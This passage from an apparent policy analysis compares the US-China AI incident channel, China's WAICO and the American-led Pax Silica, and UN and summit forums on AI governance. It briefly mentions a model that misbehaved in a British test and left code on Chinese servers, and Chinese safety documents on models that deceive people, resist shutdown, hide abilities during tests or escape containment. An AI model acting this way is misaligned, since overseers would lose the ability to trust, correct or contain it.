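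The channel did not exist in July. If it had, the real incident would almost certainly have fallen below Bessent's national security threshold, though the imagined one might well have met it. Even then, Britain could not have used the channel directly. It would have had to tell the United States, which would have had to decide whether to tell China about an American model that had misbehaved in a British test.

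Software projects publicly announce which programs need repair, and Chinese users can read the announcements as soon as anyone else, so Beijing wouldn't need the channel to learn this. In March 2024 an engineer found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use, and posted a warning on a public mailing list. The person behind it had spent years gaining the maintainer's trust, with help from apparently fake accounts that complained about slow progress. Nobody has publicly identified this person, but many researchers suspected a government was responsible.

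Chinese investigators who found code from Mythos on their servers could easily have drawn the same conclusion about the United States. Only the people who ran the test could have explained what had happened. The United States could have used the channel to tell Beijing that this was an accident and to name the fake accounts, so that investigators could check the story. It could have done this without revealing the prompts or anything else about how the model worked. Beijing might not have believed the message, but it would have had more reason to if the two desks had already exchanged smaller warnings that turned out to be true.

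## Rival international organisations for AI

The incident channel connects only the United States and China, so other governments have to discuss AI risks in larger organisations. Both countries have each started one since 2025. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is meant to cover almost every civilian aspect of AI, while the American-led Pax Silica deals mainly with supply chains. Neither has tested a model or passed on a warning, but countries may have to choose between them.

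### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Li warned an audience largely from developing countries that an AI "monopoly" was emerging. Xi Jinping promoted the proposal that autumn at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies.

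On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO did not yet legally exist.

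Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the agreement article by article. The agreement's purposes are to make AI available to everyone, create a "non-discriminatory environment" for developing it, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with AI's risks together. WAICO is supposed to match buyers with suppliers among its members, help members build their own AI abilities, support open-source work, and align members' governance rules and technical standards. Military AI is outside its scope.

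A council of all the members will make the decisions. Two-thirds of them must be present, and the council will aim for consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. Magliveras worries that if only three countries ratify at first, two could meet and one vote could be enough. The second country would have to abstain for that to happen, and an organisation of three would have little authority anyway.

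Members will pay annual contributions. Companies may contribute too if the council approves and the money doesn't distort WAICO's purposes, so a Chinese AI developer could pay for some of the work. A member can leave on a year's notice.

### Pax Silica

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The declaration, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". It is not legally binding. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after the group's second summit in June 2026, when ten joined, including the European Union. Italy signed on 31 July, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) puts the total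 in August at 25.

The United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement on AI at the June summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. In the version from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the countries support "pro-innovation regulation", investment across borders, and both open and closed models. They also plan to look for ways to export their AI technology together.

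The group's practical work is about trade. On 1 July the State Department offered grants of $1 million to $50 million, partly for a system that records where chips and minerals come from and speeds their shipment. Panama's ports and customs will try it first.

### Who belongs to which

No official list of WAICO's 38 members seems to be public, but news reports and government announcements name 29 of them. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) breaks down the original signatories by region, and TV BRICS adds several names. This was roughly the position in September 2026:

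| Membership | Countries |
|---|---|
| WAICO only | China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Georgia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Dominica, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Pakistan, Iran, Oman, Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam, Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and nine others, mostly African |
| Pax Silica only | United States, United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Philippines, India, Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and the European Union |
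| Both | Kazakhstan |
| Neither | Canada, Switzerland and, apparently, Mexico; France only through the EU |

About 110 of the UN's 193 members belong to neither group, even if the EU's signature counts for all its member states. The lists also do not follow older alliances exactly. Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO grew out of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. But two BRICS members, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed Pax Silica instead.

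Kazakhstan, whose minerals the United States wants access to, joined Pax Silica on 26 June and WAICO three weeks later. In August, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) reported on a draft American letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI statement. Under the draft, they would lose their place in the American coalition if they also joined China's framework. Al Manassa describes softer wording, under which joining China's group "could affect" a country's participation, and adds that the State Department had not yet sent the letter.

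### What membership requires

Neither founding text obliges a member to buy from any supplier or refuse one. Both give members some encouragement, though.

WAICO's service for matching buyers with suppliers would probably help Chinese companies most, because China has far more AI to sell than any other member. Beijing could also cite WAICO's purpose of a "non-discriminatory environment" against a member that banned only Chinese models. It has already called the American order against DeepSeek discriminatory. But the agreement sets no penalty for ignoring that purpose.

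The Pax Silica signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and work with suppliers "committed to fair market practices". China is the obvious target, though the declaration names no country. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, signatories will get "concierge" help with acquiring American AI products, but foreign companies seem unable to join the consortia that export them. Membership has not guaranteed easy access to chips. The American rules of November 2026 require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, a founding signatory, and to Malaysia, a founding member of WAICO.

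WAICO's formal remit has more to do with safety. Its members are supposed to address AI risks collectively, and its work on governance rules, standards and best practices could include testing. But Magliveras describes no testing body, duty to report incidents or inspections. When China ratified the agreement, it named cooperation and help for developing countries as the priorities.

The word "safety" appears in neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the AI statement. Many of the signatories work on safety elsewhere, especially in the international network of government AI institutes. That network's membership only partly overlaps with Pax Silica's. Kenya, one of the network's founders, also joined WAICO, and Canada, another founder, belongs to neither Pax Silica nor WAICO.

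### Forums that include both powers

All 193 UN members could take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, who spoke mainly about economic growth and AI adoption. The European Commission's representative, Roberto Viola, warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion whose participants found the Dialogue useful but abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

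Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building countries' AI abilities first, while most other groups put safety first. WAICO offers what many governments asked for, which helps explain its appeal.

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Despite the American vote, the panel includes both American and Chinese experts. Its members serve as individuals, however, and can't commit their governments to anything.

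The United States and China have each stayed out of one main declaration in the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England:

| Summit | Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Shared concern about serious harm from the most capable models | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
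| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Cooperation and a wider sharing of AI's benefits | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration, so governments didn't divide neatly into an American camp and a Chinese one. A year later, both superpowers accepted the New Delhi text (described in ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), after many governments had banned DeepSeek and while Beijing was blocking Nvidia's H200. The text was probably easy to accept, because the summits have moved from dangerous models towards economic benefits and none of the declarations is binding.

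Formal standards bodies do more detailed work. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI. China and the United States both take part, and an American body serves as the secretariat. In 2023 the committee published a standard for how organisations should manage their AI systems. The UN's telecommunications agency also works on AI benchmarks and held a workshop on testing in July 2026. Countries can try to dominate these bodies from within. For example, WAICO's members could agree on a standard among themselves and then vote for it together at ISO.

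At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi wanted the United States and China to coordinate on AI risks, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Trump doesn't seem to object to every agreement, because his administration had endorsed the New Delhi declaration and agreed to the incident channel with China.

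### Whether sovereignty policies create blocs

Many observers think the world is dividing over AI. Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026), in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, describe Pax Silica and WAICO as competing world orders. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts an open, Chinese-led approach with an American one built around export controls. Li Yong, a Chinese trade specialist, accuses the United States of drawing a "digital curtain" across the market.

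Sovereignty policies could gradually divide countries into rival blocs. A government might refuse one foreign supplier and buy from a friendlier country. Its engineers would then learn that country's tools, its regulators would adopt standards that suit those tools, and its diplomats would join that country's international organisation. After some years, the two blocs would test models differently and disagree about what counts as safe, and a government that wanted to change sides would have to replace its equipment as well as its rules.

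The membership lists give this argument some support. Australia, Germany, India, Italy, the Netherlands and South Korea all took some action against DeepSeek and later signed Pax Silica, and the main government bans all came from countries outside WAICO. But most of these measures date from early 2025, months before Pax Silica existed, so membership can't have caused them. The bans may have made it easier to join, or friendship with Washington may explain both. Singapore, however, signed without any known nationwide ban on DeepSeek.

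The European Union does not fit this argument well. The Commission proposed rules that would keep most American companies out of the EU's most sensitive cloud contracts, and about three weeks later it signed Pax Silica for the EU. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a commitment to AI and supply-chain security. Europe evidently wants sovereignty from its partners too, which makes it an unreliable member of any American bloc.

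Membership also has little bearing on which models people can use. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. The figures aren't broken down by country, but a developer in Seoul can download Qwen as easily as one in Jakarta.

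The claim about separate norms is still a prediction. Pax Silica has no safety norms, and WAICO has not had time to write any. The draft American letter is the best evidence that real blocs may form, because it would bar countries from belonging to both. Neither founding text contains that condition.

### Shared worries about AI

One reply is that the two governments increasingly worry about the same things. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements about these worries. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In September a Chinese standards committee published a new version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses models that deceive people, resist shutdown, hide their abilities during tests or break out of containment. Western researchers are also concerned about all of these behaviours.

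MIRI, an American research institute, wants international limits on AI and chose statements that show China is open to them. The quotations are real, but they don't show how much China's worries about AI matter to it compared with its other aims. They come mostly from speeches and national documents, while WAICO's agreement mentions risks only in general terms. The Pax Silica texts contain nothing comparable to the Chinese framework. Countries could therefore agree about the dangers of AI while their new organisations do nothing about them.

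Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also saw convergence, partly because the UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report identify many of the same problems, from cyberattacks to biological risks. This overlap is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because the two reports are not independent. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Both reports are also the work of experts, whose agreement doesn't bind any government.

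### Whether small groups agree faster

Defenders of smaller organisations argue that waiting for 193 countries takes too long. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges complaints that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and non-binding, but still thinks it is the best-placed of its kind.

Smaller groups have moved faster than the UN. In September 2024, UN members committed to a dialogue on AI, and they held the first session 22 months later. China's proposal for WAICO became a signed agreement in 12 months. Pax Silica grew from 7 signatories to 25 in less than eight months. The United States and China announced their incident channel about four months after agreeing to talk.

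International groups have found it easier to move quickly on trade and general promises than on safety. The G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France in June 2026, just after the American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. Its leaders promised closer coordination on the risks of advanced AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima Process. Three months later, the White House asked developers to let American authorities test new models before the authorities of Britain, a fellow G7 member.

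A small group also has to include the right countries. If Pax Silica agreed on how to report AI accidents, China would not be part of that agreement. For risks that cross between the United States and China, the most important small group is their bilateral channel, and it is not yet known whether that channel is working.

### Countries that work with both sides

Singapore is the best-known example of a middle power trying to avoid choosing between rival AI organisations. It helped found Pax Silica, belongs to the network of AI institutes and has led some of the network's joint tests. On 9 September 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and would consider it alongside its other partnerships, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

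Teo's main practical concern is interoperability, the ability of AI systems and rules from different countries to work together. Singapore's companies sell to both sides, so incompatible standards would make them do the same work twice. Yam News' *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織* (2026) also quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, who thinks membership could give the country more influence over standards if WAICO works independently. It is too early to know whether WAICO will do so.

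Both texts allow Singapore's approach. WAICO is open to every state, and the Pax Silica Declaration does not forbid membership of other groups. Kazakhstan has signed both, although the United States may be more patient with it than with other countries because of its minerals.

The pressure on such countries is growing. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy specialist in Singapore, observes in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) that the big powers have become more willing to apply it in public. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has no common position. Seven of its eleven members have signed WAICO's agreement, while only two, Singapore and the Philippines, belonged to Pax Silica in September. Wong and colleagues think the region can still keep its options open if it organises itself better. A joint refusal to choose would be harder for Washington to punish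 than a refusal by Singapore alone.

A country that gave in to the American letter would lose its vote in WAICO but could still work with China on safety, because the reported draft concerns only membership of China's framework. Singapore, for example, could still host a joint test or negotiate with both countries at ISO, whichever groups it belonged to.
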